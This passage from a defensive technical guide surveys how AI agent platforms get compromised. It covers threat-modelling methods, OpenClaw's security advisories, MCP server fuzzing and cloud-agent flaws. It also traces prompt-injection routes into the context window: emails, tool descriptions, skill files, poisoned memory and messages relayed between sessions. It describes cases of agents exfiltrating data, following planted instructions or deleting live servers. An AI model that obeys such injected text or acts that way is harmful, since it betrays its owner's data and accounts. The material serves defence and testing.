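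| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | A request to a website carries part of a private file |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | A huge document uses up the owner's model budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that one should not have | A correspondent gets the assistant to run a command |

In the version called STRIDE per element, the analyst visits every element in turn and considers the threats that a standard chart assigns to its type. The usual chart assigns spoofing and repudiation to external entities, and all six threats to processes. Data stores and data flows get tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. For the example platform, the number of questions before counting any data flows is:

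(4 entities × 2) + (6 processes × 6) + (5 stores × 3) = 8 + 36 + 15 = 59.

Many threat-modelling questions have quick answers, but some lead directly to real flaws. If an analyst had asked how the flow from NanoClaw's container to its host could disclose information, they would have had to find out which files the host reads when the agent names an attachment, and this file handling was the cause of CVE-2026-7875.

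STRIDE can also help an analyst identify prompt injection. Under elevation of privilege, the analyst asks whether someone who is only allowed to write to the owner could cause an action that only the owner is allowed to take. But the chart doesn't show that text can act as an instruction, so an analyst who doesn't already know this may answer no.

### Additions for agents

Ken Huang designed MAESTRO to fill such gaps. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025), he argues that STRIDE is too narrow to cover autonomous behaviour, interactions between agents and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from or uses. This overstates the problem for data poisoning, which an analyst can treat as tampering under STRIDE, as Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*. A list of threats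 written for agents is still useful because it reminds the analyst to look for such attacks.

MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers. The analyst considers the threats in each layer and then how a failure in one could affect the others.

| Layer | Part of the example platform | A threat to consider |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The provider's model | An email steers the model |
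| 2. Data operations | The memory store | A stranger's text becomes a lasting note |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The agent loop and tool runner | Injected text leads to a harmful command |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The container and the gateway's network settings | The gateway accepts connections from the whole network |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The logs | Nobody notices an unusual series of tool calls |
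| 6. Security and compliance | The list of permitted senders | A setting lets anyone message the assistant |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Skills written by others | The owner installs a malicious skill |

*OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) applies this method to OpenClaw's code. It lists 34 threats in the first six layers alone, each with a severity and a mitigation. The exercise revealed that some defences were missing, such as a way to detect unusual behaviour while the agent runs. But a listed mitigation is not evidence that a threat is under control, because many of the mitigations are recommendations, and others, such as filtering messages for injected instructions, reduce a threat without removing it.

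The list is also fairly general. None of its 34 entries specifically describes a model rewriting the gateway's settings, which was the subject of the advisory less than three months later. The closest entry covers tool misuse through prompt injection, but an analyst would still have had to apply it to each tool and work out the worst that tool could do.

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, publishes shorter checklists. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications includes prompt injection, supply-chain vulnerabilities and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power or independence than its task needs. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications focuses on systems that take actions, and includes hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools, abusing its identity and privileges, and poisoning its memory. A useful way to combine the methods is to draw the diagram, apply STRIDE, and then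 check the agentic list at every point where the model reads text or requests an action.

The analyst also has to rank the threats found. Aviv and colleagues used MAESTRO on the payment protocol and found 48 threats. There are five ways to deploy the protocol, and they scored each threat separately for every one in which it applied. Only eight threats scored high in any of them. No complete public deployment existed, so the researchers built a test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. For the example platform, each threat that remains after this ranking should lead to a new claim, a change in the design, or a written decision to accept the risk.

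### How much these methods find

Few studies have measured how well threat modelling works, and their results are discouraging. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, asked 45 master's students to analyse a home-monitoring system, mostly in pairs. Some used STRIDE per element, while others used STRIDE per interaction, which examines each exchange between elements, such as a sensor sending a reading to a gateway.

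The average precision was 0.40 per element and 0.43 per interaction, so on average more than half of the threats a team listed were wrong. In the earlier experiment that this one repeated, larger teams with more time reached 0.62 and 0.58. Most of the students in the later experiment were new to the method, so experienced analysts might do better. The researchers also marked a threat as wrong if the team hadn't described it properly.

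Missed threats are more dangerous than wrong entries, which waste time, but Mbaka and Tuma didn't measure recall. They found that teams identified fewer threats of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of other kinds. This is worrying for agent platforms because prompt injection typically gives an outsider powers that belong to the owner.

To test three methods designed for AI systems, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied each to a real company's software, which reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports with the help of a language model. They compared the results with OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, nine of whose categories were relevant to this software.

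| Method | Relevant categories covered | Covered prompt injection | Covered excessive agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIaaS framework | 3 of 9 | No | No |
| ADMIn | 4 of 9 | Yes | No |
| ThreatFinderAI | 4 of 9 | Yes | No |

All three methods also missed supply-chain problems and unsafe handling of the model's output. The researchers studied only one system, had to judge which threats belonged to which category, and didn't test MAESTRO. A method can cover a category without finding every flaw in it, so the true share of missed flaws could be higher or lower.

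The methods did help the company. After reading the results, one of its developers said the team would not otherwise have noticed the risk of data leaking through cloud services. The evidence supports using these methods to generate questions, but a threat model with no open items doesn't show that a platform is safe.

### Two quick screens

All three methods in that test missed excessive agency, but a much simpler check can catch one dangerous form of it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", thinks users should entirely avoid combining three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent that has all three can read a stranger's instructions, collect the owner's secrets and send them to the stranger.

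The screen doesn't require an estimate of how often attacks succeed. Willison distrusts products marketed as stopping 95 percent of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. Removing a capability stops the theft even if the model follows every injected instruction. Outgoing communication is usually the easiest capability to restrict. OpenAI did this in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests but doesn't remove injected text from what the model reads.

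The trifecta covers only data theft. An assistant with no way to send data out would pass the screen, but a stranger's email could still make it delete the owner's files or save a false due date for the plumber's invoice.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adds this kind of damage. It allows an agent to have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
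- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

An email assistant could satisfy the rule by reading only messages from trusted senders, working without access to real data, or sending mail only to trusted recipients. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must not act alone. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must have another reliable way to check them.

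Human approval may be a weak substitute. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89 percent of these actions. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without thinking, and that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or false information in its replies.

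The words "in one session" leave another gap in the rule, because saved notes outlast a session. Without access to private data, the example assistant could read web pages and save a note on Monday, then read private files and send mail on Tuesday. Each session would appear to satisfy the rule. The platform should treat a saved note as untrustworthy input if any of its words came from outside.

Both screens also concern only attacks that go through the model, so neither would have caught nanobot's open bridge.

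### Counting the combinations

The trifecta can also guide a tool-by-tool check of the example platform. The tools "read mail", "list calendar" and "fetch page" bring in untrusted text. "Read mail", "list calendar" and "read file" read private data. "Send mail", "fetch page" and "run command" can send data out. "Fetch page" can do so because the address it requests can contain data, which the website's owner receives.

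An attack needs one tool from each group, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. In one, an attacker uses a calendar invitation to ask for a tax file, and the assistant reads the file and sends its contents out in a web request. Nine combinations need only two tools, because one tool covers two of the groups. For example, a stranger could ask by email for other messages in the mailbox, which takes only "read mail" and "send mail".

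The owner can reduce the number by restricting how data can leave. If mail and web requests go through services outside the container, cutting the container's own network access stops "run command" from sending data but leaves the other two tools working.

| Restriction | Tools that can still send data out | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Send mail", "fetch page", "run command" | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 |
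| The container has no network access | "Send mail", "fetch page" | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 |
| Mail also goes only to the owner's address | "Fetch page" | 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 |

These numbers count the routes the verifier has to examine, not how likely an attack is. An attacker needs only one route, so an assistant with nine combinations still fails both screens. All nine use "fetch page", and the owner could close them by restricting the tool to addresses they have typed.

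Exceptions can undo such a rule. Anthropic had limited Claude's web tool to addresses that came from the user or from a search, but the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison describes how Ayush Paul used this exception in July 2026 to extract a user's name, home city and employer, one letter at a time, through a site full of links. Anthropic then removed the exception.

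Paul's attack also exposes a weakness in the count, because Claude didn't need a tool to read the private data. Notes about the user were already in its context window. The example platform also puts saved notes and recent conversation in the context window, so "fetch page" alone could both bring in a stranger's instructions and send those notes out.

Two other cases Willison reports show why the verifier must check what each restriction actually does. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send mail to its user's own inbox without approval. These messages could contain images stored on outside websites, and when the user opened one, the request for an image could carry data to an attacker. If the example owner's mail program loads such images, restricting mail to the owner's address leaves the count at 18.

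Claude Cowork limited outgoing traffic to a list of approved sites, including Anthropic's own service for developers. Researchers at the security company PromptArmor got the agent to upload files to an attacker's account on that service. Attackers can therefore extract data through even a reputable site if strangers can have accounts there.

The result also depends on how the verifier classifies each tool. Files and command output may come from outsiders, and "run command" can also read any private files the container can access. If these are included, five tools bring in untrusted text and four read private data, so the total number of combinations rises from 27 to 5 × 4 × 3 = 60. The two restrictions then leave 20 instead of nine.

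Meta's rule gives another number because it also counts changing state. With both restrictions in place, "write file", "save memory" and "run command" can still change state, and "fetch page" can still send data out. If the other tools keep their original classification, 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations remain. In 27 of these, the stranger receives nothing but may still be able to damage the owner's files or plant a false note.

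## Flaws in the code around the model and the checks that find them

The count of combinations is accurate only if every restriction works. If the owner limits "send mail" to one address or cuts off the container's network, ordinary code has to enforce the restriction, and that code can have bugs. OpenClaw's 470 advisories are a useful record of such bugs, because researchers filed them within eleven weeks and Suwansathit and colleagues sorted all of them.

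### Where the 470 advisories fall

Suwansathit and colleagues assigned each advisory to the part of the platform where the vulnerable operation happens, and mapped those parts to the stages of an attack, such as gaining access or raising privileges. For representative flaws, they also compared the code before and after the fix, which often shows what the developers had assumed.

The advisories date from 31 January to 15 April 2026. Many of the researchers' detailed figures still come from an earlier count of 190 in February. For example, the 13 identity flaws they report in the channel adapters are out of the 35 counted in February, not the 119 counted in April.

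| Component | February | April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel adapters | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Three others | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

The command policy determines which shell commands may run without the owner's approval. Tool dispatch carries out tool calls that involve files, the browser and other programs.

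Only 11 advisories concern the context window, so most of the recorded flaws are in code that would need checking even if nobody could fool the model. This low count doesn't show that prompt injection is rare, because OpenClaw's maintainers don't treat it as a vulnerability by itself.

The ranking also depends on where researchers looked. The command policy fell from first in February to third in April, even though its total grew by 31. Areas with few advisories can still have serious flaws. At the container boundary, 16 of the 39 advisories (41 percent) are high or critical, compared with 45 percent for the gateway.

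The gateway's flaws include leaked access tokens, missing authorisation checks and scripts injected into web pages. An attacker can combine flaws from three advisories in the set to run commands on the host. The other large groups of flaws have simpler causes, which a verifier can look for on any platform.

### Changeable names used as identity

A channel adapter has to check whether a message comes from someone the owner has approved. Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, gives each user a permanent ID and a display name that the user can change. OpenClaw's adapter accepted a match on either. If the owner had approved "alice", any user of that chat server could change their display name to "alice" and give the assistant orders.

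Telegram gives each account a permanent number and an optional username. If a user gives up a username, someone else can claim it, so an allowlist entry that was safe when the owner wrote it could later admit a stranger. Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 flaws of this kind in adapters for services including Telegram, Google Chat, Discord, Matrix and iMessage. In each case the developer had used the recognisable name instead of the permanent ID, even though the service's documentation distinguished between them.

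Let *allow(i, n)* be the adapter's decision for a sender with ID *i* and name *n*. The adapter should satisfy this property:

for every ID *i* and any two names *n* and *m*, *allow(i, n)* = *allow(i, m)*.

A tester could have disproved the property for Nextcloud Talk by sending two messages from one unapproved account, one before and one after changing its name. The fix removed the name from the function's inputs, so the property now holds whatever the rest of the function does. It also removed "matched by name" from the list of possible results, and the compiler reports an error if other code still expects that result.

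Telegram's fix needed more work, because many owners had approved people by username and the fix would have locked those people out. The developers added a repair command that looks up each username and replaces it with the account's numeric ID. The lookup returns whoever holds the username now, so if an approved contact had already lost theirs, the repair could make the new holder's access permanent. Owners should therefore check the result.

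### Tests that required the flaw

Before the fix, a passing test checked that the platform delivered Telegram group messages from senders approved by username, which was the flaw. The fix changed the test's title and lowered the expected number of deliveries from one to zero, so the test now checks that the platform blocks these messages.

Nextcloud Talk's matching by name also passed its tests, and the test data for OpenClaw's sandbox included a setting that gave the container control of Docker.

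Test coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing, would not have exposed any of this. A test suite could reach 100 percent coverage of the Telegram check and still pass when the check lets a stranger in. Low coverage is a useful warning because it identifies code that no test has run, but coverage does not measure whether the tests expect the right results.

A test that passes only when a flaw is present helps to preserve that flaw. If a developer removes matching by username, the test will fail, and the developer may think they have broken something and restore the matching.

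The verifier should therefore take the expected results from the security claims, not from the code's present behaviour. The verifier can start by collecting every test that expects the platform to grant access, noting what condition the sender met, and considering who else could meet it. The verifier should then add tests that expect a refusal. For the example platform, one such test would send a message from an unknown account with the owner's display name. A separate test would change the owner's display name and confirm that the owner can still get in.

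### Unverified webhooks

Many messaging services deliver each new message by sending a request to a webhook, which is an address on the platform. Anyone who learns the address can also send requests to it, so the service usually signs its own. In a common method called HMAC, the service and the platform share a secret key *k*, and the service sends a short code, *HMAC(k, m)*, with each message *m*. The platform recomputes the code from the message it received and rejects the message if the two codes differ. Someone without the key cannot, in practice, produce the right code for a forged message.

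Ten of February's channel advisories involved platforms that accepted messages without this check. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the adapter for Telnyx, a telephone service, lacked the check, and the Telegram adapter skipped it when it shouldn't have. The adapter for Twilio, another telephone service, had an exception for requests from the same machine. The documentation called this option "less secure", which understates the problem because those requests weren't checked at all.

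The exception relies on the assumption that every local connection comes from trusted software, which also undermined nanobot's first fix. This is especially risky for webhooks because many owners receive outside requests through a proxy, a program that forwards traffic. If the proxy runs on the same machine, every forwarded request looks local.

The fix is to verify the signature on every request. A tester can check this by sending one genuine signed request unchanged, then without its signature, then with the original signature but a changed message, and then unsigned through the proxy. Only the first should get through. The tester should also resend the genuine request a day later, because a valid signature doesn't prove that the message is new.

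### Command filters that disagree with the shell

OpenClaw's command policy compares each command with a list of approved ones. Between 22 and 24 February, the developers fixed three ways to bypass it, treating each as a separate bug. Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that a program can tell what a command will do from its text.

In the first flaw, the shell and the filter treated a line break differently, so the filter missed a command nested inside another. In the second, when an owner approved one tool in a program that bundles many, including a shell, the platform saved the approval for the whole bundle. In the third, the filter blocked a dangerous option by its full name, but the program also accepted abbreviations.

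The developers now reject commands with that kind of line break, look inside the bundles, and expand shortened options before checking them. Looking inside the bundles required a new module because the original code had a fixed list of programs that can start other programs and made no provision for any that were missing from it.

Suwansathit and colleagues suggest going further and running approved commands without a shell. The platform would give the operating system a program's name and a separate list of arguments, instead of text for a shell to interpret. This would remove the first problem but not the other two, because the bundle and the program interpret their own arguments. Each approved program would still need its own rules, so the example platform's owner has good reason to approve only a few simple ones.

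A tester can find such disagreements by generating many commands, giving each to both the filter and a real shell in a disposable container, and comparing the programs the filter predicted with those that actually started. Any difference is a bug in the filter, even if the command was harmless. The commands should come from the shell's grammar and the programs' manuals, because examples the developers make up will probably share the filter's mistakes.

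### Paths that the platform checks too early

Eight of the February advisories describe tools that could reach files outside their permitted folder. The code checked that a path began inside the folder, but the operating system then followed a link in the path to a file somewhere else. NanoClaw's file forwarding had a similar flaw.

The platform needs a file's real location, after the system has followed every link in its path, to be inside the permitted folder, but the code only checked the path as written. The fix is to find the real location, check it, and then open exactly that file. A hostile program might still swap the file for a link between the check and the opening. Where the operating system allows it, the safest approach is to have the system refuse any path that leads outside the folder when it opens the file.

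Seven OpenClaw advisories concern a network guard that blocked internal addresses in their usual notation but allowed other notations for the same destination. Another seven concern size limits that the code checked only after allocating the memory. A reviewer can look for these flaws by tracing a value from the check to the operation and confirming that the check comes first and that the operation uses the same value in the same form.

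To test for the file flaw, the tester puts a unique phrase in a file outside the folder and creates a link to that file inside the folder. The tester then requests the link through every tool that can read, copy, unpack or send files, and searches the results for the phrase. A refusal from one tool isn't enough, since other tools may use different code.

### Sandbox settings that nobody validates

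OpenClaw runs sandboxed tools in a Docker container, and it used to pass the container's settings straight to Docker. The developers had assumed that only the operator could write those settings. But a malicious plugin, an altered configuration file or an agent with access to the settings could also change them.

The settings could share sensitive folders from the host, connect the container to the host's network or switch off some of the kernel's protections. They could also share the socket that programs use to control Docker, and a program that can reach this socket can start a new container with access to the host's entire disk. The isolation came entirely from Docker's defaults, as Suwansathit and colleagues observe, and OpenClaw did nothing to enforce them.

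The fix added 691 lines and removed six. A new module blocks the sharing of certain system folders and any folder that contains them. This is an improvement, but it relies on a list of forbidden items, like the one in OpenClaw's settings guard that went out of date. The folders that the study names don't include ordinary users' home folders, where most private files are. A short list of folders that the container is allowed to access would be safer.

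The verifier should inspect the running container as well as the configuration file. Docker can list the container's shared folders, network and active protections, and the verifier can compare these with the security claim. The verifier should also find out which people and programs can change each setting.

### One shared check or fifteen local ones

OpenClaw had adapters for 15 messaging services, each with its own code for approving senders and verifying webhooks. Suwansathit and colleagues think this explains why the same errors recurred. They argue that one shared identity check, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13 identity flaws, and that a common set of webhook tests would have revealed the missing checks before release.

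This is plausible, but sharing code doesn't make it correct. Suppose that each developer has a 95 percent chance of getting a check right, independently of the others. The chance that all 15 local checks are right is then

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46 percent.

A single shared check has a 95 percent chance of being right, but if it is wrong, all 15 adapters are flawed. The average number of flawed adapters is therefore 0.75, whether the adapters share one check or each have their own. An owner who uses only Telegram has a 5 percent chance of a flawed check either way.

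The advantage is that reviewers can put the effort of 15 audits into one. If this reduces the chance of an error to 1 percent, the average number of flawed adapters falls from 0.75 to 0.15. One correction also reaches every adapter. Independent development might still be worthwhile if it made shared mistakes less likely, but here developers working separately made the same mistake on one service after another.

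Independent modules let a volunteer add a new service without changing code that everyone else relies on, and they keep an error in one adapter from interrupting the other 14. Messaging services also differ in how they identify users and sign requests, so each adapter needs some code of its own.

A sensible design would have each adapter extract the sender's permanent ID and the request's signature, and leave the decision to shared code. The shared code would compare the ID with the approved list and refuse any request without a valid signature. Every new adapter would also have to pass the common tests. An adapter could still present a username as a permanent ID, but a reviewer would only need to check in the service's documentation that the ID is permanent, rather than read a whole policy.

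### The same flaws in MCP servers

OpenClaw's flaws might reflect the habits of one group of developers. MCP servers provide a broader test because many unrelated people write them. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) tested 273 open-source servers and found 253 bugs in 118 (43 percent) of them.

The researchers' program, ToFu, tests tools by fuzzing, which means running them automatically on large numbers of generated inputs. Most fuzzers look for crashes, but a tool can return the wrong file without crashing. ToFu therefore chooses its checks using the description that each tool gives to the model. For example, if the description says that an argument is a path inside a workspace, a language model picks a suitable check from a library of 74. ToFu then calls the tool with hostile values for 60 seconds. Ordinary code judges the results, and for Python tools it can also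 record which files they open.

ToFu first reported 508 possible bugs. The researchers tried to reproduce each one and considered the server's purpose, so that they wouldn't count a server built to run scripts as vulnerable just for running them. They rejected 103 reports and merged another 152 as duplicates.

| Kind of bug | Number | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | The tool returns hostile input without making it harmless |
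| Path traversal | 64 | The tool reaches files outside the permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | The input creates false entries in a log |
| Forbidden request | 7 | The tool contacts an address it should refuse |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | The tool sends out data it should keep |
| Command injection | 3 | The input runs as a command |
| Leftover file | 1 | The tool fails to delete a temporary file |

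The 43 percent figure overstates the danger, because 68 percent of the bugs are reflected output and log injection, which usually cause harm only if another program displays or trusts the result. The 64 path bugs are more worrying and closely match the OpenClaw findings. The survey tested only tool calls, so it couldn't confirm the webhook and identity flaws.

The sample may not be typical either. The researchers chose servers written in Python or JavaScript with at least ten stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity. About four-fifths of the 1,404 that offered tools then dropped out, for instance because they wouldn't build or needed an account with another service.

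*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) scanned far more repositories and found a much lower rate. It confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws in 39,884 repositories, so at most 0.27 percent were affected. The scan covered only command injection, path traversal and forbidden requests. The program first uses taint tracking to find arguments that reach a dangerous operation unchecked, then counts a flaw only if a prompt can get a real agent to trigger it. In one desktop assistant, a file-writing tool inserted the file's path into a shell command that ran with full administrator rights inside the container.

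Ananto and colleagues also ran VIPER-MCP on their own set of 273 servers, where it confirmed flaws in 11, or 4 percent. The choice of servers therefore explains part of the gap, and the standard of proof explains much of the rest. Requiring a successful prompt helps in deciding what to fix first. But a claim about a compromised model has to hold for any arguments the model might pass, so ToFu's looser standard suits that claim better. Ananto and colleagues also found that in six agent frameworks, text formatted as a tool call could run as one if the model merely repeated it.

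The researchers compared ToFu with five other methods on the same servers.

| Method | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu |
|---|---|---|
| ToFu, after manual review | 118 | |
| Review by a language model, Claude Sonnet 5 | 119 | 71 |
| CodeQL, which searches code for known weaknesses | 95 | 56 |
| ToolFuzz, which tests whether an agent can use the tools | 92 | 56 |
| VIPER-MCP, taint tracking alone | 48 | 36 |
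| Cisco MCP Scanner, which examines code and descriptions | 46 | 23 |

The other methods together flagged 198 servers, and ToFu found no confirmed bug in 88 of them. Many of these extra warnings may be false or concern something other than security. But in about 63 percent of the cases that ToFu missed, the server didn't start properly or rejected every input before its main code ran. On one server, ToFu called all 123 tools, but only one ever succeeded because the rest failed at login. A report of "no bugs found" should therefore state how many tools worked during the test.

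Fuzzing also gives different results each time. Three full runs reported 436, 428 and 427 possible bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three. A verifier should run the fuzzer several times, keep all the findings and combine it with a method that examines the code. The fuzzer should also run inside its own sandbox, because during the survey one server deleted files outside its workspace and another started processes without limit.

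### Hosted platforms

Google and Amazon also sell agent platforms that run on their own infrastructure. The evidence here is a set of individual findings, mostly from security companies with products to sell, so it can show that large providers make the same errors but not how often.

The closest match to OpenClaw's command filter is in AgentCore, a platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) describes a function that installs Python packages in a sandbox by inserting their names into a shell command. The function rejected names containing certain characters, but *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that its list of forbidden characters left out one command separator. AWS then required names to match a pattern, but the pattern accepted almost anything in the part of a name that lists optional features. Sergio Garcia, who had found the first flaw,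 used that part to get a command through.

The second fix made the pattern stricter and put each name in quotation marks, so that the shell treats it as text. Both measures are necessary because quoting only controls how the shell interprets a name. The installer might still take a quoted name as one of its own options, which the first flaw also let attackers use to download packages from a server of their choice. In its June bulletin, AWS warned developers about input from users and other outside sources, and in its July bulletin, *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), it added "model-generated input" to the warning.

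AgentCore also had a version of the identity flaw. Its starter toolkit didn't verify who owned a storage bucket (an online container for files), which could let an attacker insert code while a customer was building an agent, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026).

AWS advertised a sandbox mode with "complete isolation with no external access", but BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, found that code inside could still make DNS queries, which look up the addresses of websites. A query can contain data, and an attacker can run the server that answers it, so the researchers were able to send out files and receive commands. AWS confirmed the problem in September 2025, released a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. It stopped the queries from getting out in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published the details. If the example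 platform's owner cuts off the container's network, they should check that this also stops DNS queries.

The most serious finding at Google concerned Dialogflow CX, a service for building chatbots. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) reports that permission to edit one chatbot also allowed the holder to run Python code. All the chatbots in a customer's project that used this feature shared one environment, and the program file that ran their code was writable. Someone with that permission could therefore replace the file, then read and alter conversations with the other chatbots. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attack didn't involve the model. Google completed its fix in June 2026, and Varonis knew of no attacks before then. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026) records a separate flaw in the same service, a missing authorisation check with a severity score of 9.4.

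A customer could have tested for the shared environment by creating two chatbots, writing a harmless file from one and looking for it from the other. This test doesn't require the provider's source code, but the customer has to think of checking the boundary between the chatbots and have permission to do so.

Google and Amazon both gave agents overly broad permissions by default. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the default identity for agents on Google's Vertex AI platform could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. BeyondTrust found that the starter toolkit for Amazon's AgentCore gave agents a role that could read all of a customer's stored files and secrets.

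Google responded by documenting the arrangement and advising customers to supply an account with fewer permissions. AWS added a warning, quoted by Unit 42, that its default roles are "designed for development and testing purposes". Both companies leave the change to the customer. Before release, a verifier should list everything the agent's account can reach, remove access its tasks don't need, and then try, from inside the sandbox, to read a file the account should no longer reach.

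## Flaws that enter through text the model reads

A developer could fix every flaw in the last section and still have an assistant that sends the owner's files to a stranger. Suppose the owner asks the example platform to email a tax return to a new accountant. The model produces a "send mail" call with the accountant's address and the file. Now suppose the owner asks only for a summary of new mail, but one message contains a request to send the tax return to that same address. If the model follows that request, it produces an identical call.

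The call is identical in the two cases, so the platform's decision about it must be the same. However well the check is written, the platform must either allow the theft or block the owner's own request. The cases differ only in who wanted the email sent, and the call contains no record of that. Suwansathit and colleagues write that the policy engine "sees a legitimate tool call" but cannot detect the intent behind it.

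### The confused deputy

An agent that obeys such a message is a confused deputy, as NanoClaw's host was when it fetched files for a hijacked agent. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission gave the billing file's name as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission.

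The compiler acted with two sets of permissions, its own and the user's, and could not specify which set applied to a given file. An agent has the same problem on a larger scale. It can use the owner's mail account, files and logins, and it takes requests from a context window that many people can write to. A user could mislead Hardy's compiler only by supplying a file name, but a stranger can mislead an agent with any sentence it reads.

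Web browsers faced a version of this problem in the 1990s and addressed it mainly with the same-origin policy, the limit on reading across sites that didn't cover nanobot's bridge. *Grand Theft Atlas*, by Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for AI agents, argues that agentic browsers undo this protection. In these browsers, a model reads pages and clicks for the user in every account where the user is logged in. A comment on one site can therefore lead the model to act on another, even though no script crosses between them.

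### Finding every route into the context window

A verifier can find these routes by starting from the code that assembles the context window and tracing each piece of text back to everyone who can write it. To check the resulting list, the verifier puts a unique phrase in each field that an outsider controls, uses the platform normally, and searches the complete input sent to the model. If a phrase appears somewhere the list doesn't account for, the list is missing a route. The verifier has to record the input at the last step before the request leaves for the provider, since a recording made earlier may miss text that later modules add.

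Web pages and email are the obvious routes for these flaws, but the verifier lists every tool that returns text and every field in its results, including attachments, comments and calendar invitations. The screen does not reliably show the owner what the model receives. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes a test on a browser agent in which a friendly email about coffee also carried instructions in hidden text and in an image.

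Metadata is easier to overlook because developers think of it as labelling. Suwansathit and colleagues describe four OpenClaw advisories in which outsiders' text reached the model through a Slack channel description, the headers in an error log, a link name and a file path. OpenClaw put the Slack text into the system prompt, the standing instructions that models are trained to prioritize. A search for tools that return text would miss all four. The verifier should check every place where the code inserts a variable into the model's input and identify who can set its value. For example, an outsider may have chosen a folder's name if the folder came from someone else's archive.

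The model learns what each tool does from its description, and with an MCP server, an outsider writes that description. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. A malicious server offered a harmless "random fact of the day" tool alongside a genuine WhatsApp server. It later changed the tool's description, and the new wording led the agent to send the user's message history to an attacker through the WhatsApp tool. The user had already approved that tool, so approving tools one by one gave no protection. Checking descriptions only at installation would also have missed this attack, so the verifier records the full list of tools sent with each model call, including the descriptions of individual arguments, and compares it with the reviewed version to find every change.

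The model is designed to treat skill files as instructions. OpenClaw's loader reads them from the workspace and any other folder listed in its configuration, so the verifier has to check all of those folders and every file that a skill tells the agent to open. Coding agents also read the instruction files that many software projects contain, so anyone who can add such a file to a project can give the agent instructions directly.

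Wang and colleagues point out that an agent with stored memory may retrieve poisoned content repeatedly, long after its source has disappeared. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, published in August 2026, in which an agent stores hidden text from a web page as a "fact" and relies on it weeks later in unrelated tasks.

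Attackers can also plant text in stores that people don't think of as memory. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that researchers planted false entries in the browser history, which agents then read as facts about the user. Google's Gemini deleted live servers in the victim's Amazon account, and OpenAI's Atlas browser gave the attacker access to a private code repository. The verifier should therefore list everything that a later run can read, such as notes, summaries, history and workspace files, and everything that can write to each. One useful test is to plant a phrase in one session, start a new session on an unrelated task, and check whether the phrase appears in the model's input.

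The last route is text from other agents, which can arrive as a message, a returned result, or a file in a shared folder. The verifier has to trace each of these back to what the sending agent had read, because a well-protected agent may still forward text written by a stranger.

### The messages OpenClaw stored as the user's

OpenClaw can run several sessions, each with its own conversation, and one session can send a message to another. OpenClaw used to store these messages in the receiving session as if the user had typed them. The platform gives each entry in a conversation a role, such as "user" or "tool result", and developers train models to give the user's entries more weight. If the first session had read a hostile web page, its message could pass on the page's request, which would then have the weight of a user's request in the second session. Anyone who later read the stored conversation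 would also have thought the user had made the request.

The fix added provenance labels, which record that a message came from another session. Such a label can satisfy a precise property:

for every stored message *m*, if another session sent *m*, then *label(m)* = "other session".

Ordinary code sets the label, so a verifier can test this property, or even prove it, without involving the model. The verifier sends a message between sessions and checks that the label remains after a restart and after the platform summarizes a long conversation. Another test message should contain text that imitates a label and claims to come from the user. The platform passes if it keeps the real label in a field that the sender cannot write to.

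But the owner wants something stronger:

for every stored message *m*, if *label(m)* ≠ "user", then *m* never causes an action that the owner would refuse.

The label doesn't guarantee this, because it is only a few more words in the model's context window, and the model can ignore them. A good model may be more careful when it sees the label, which is useful.

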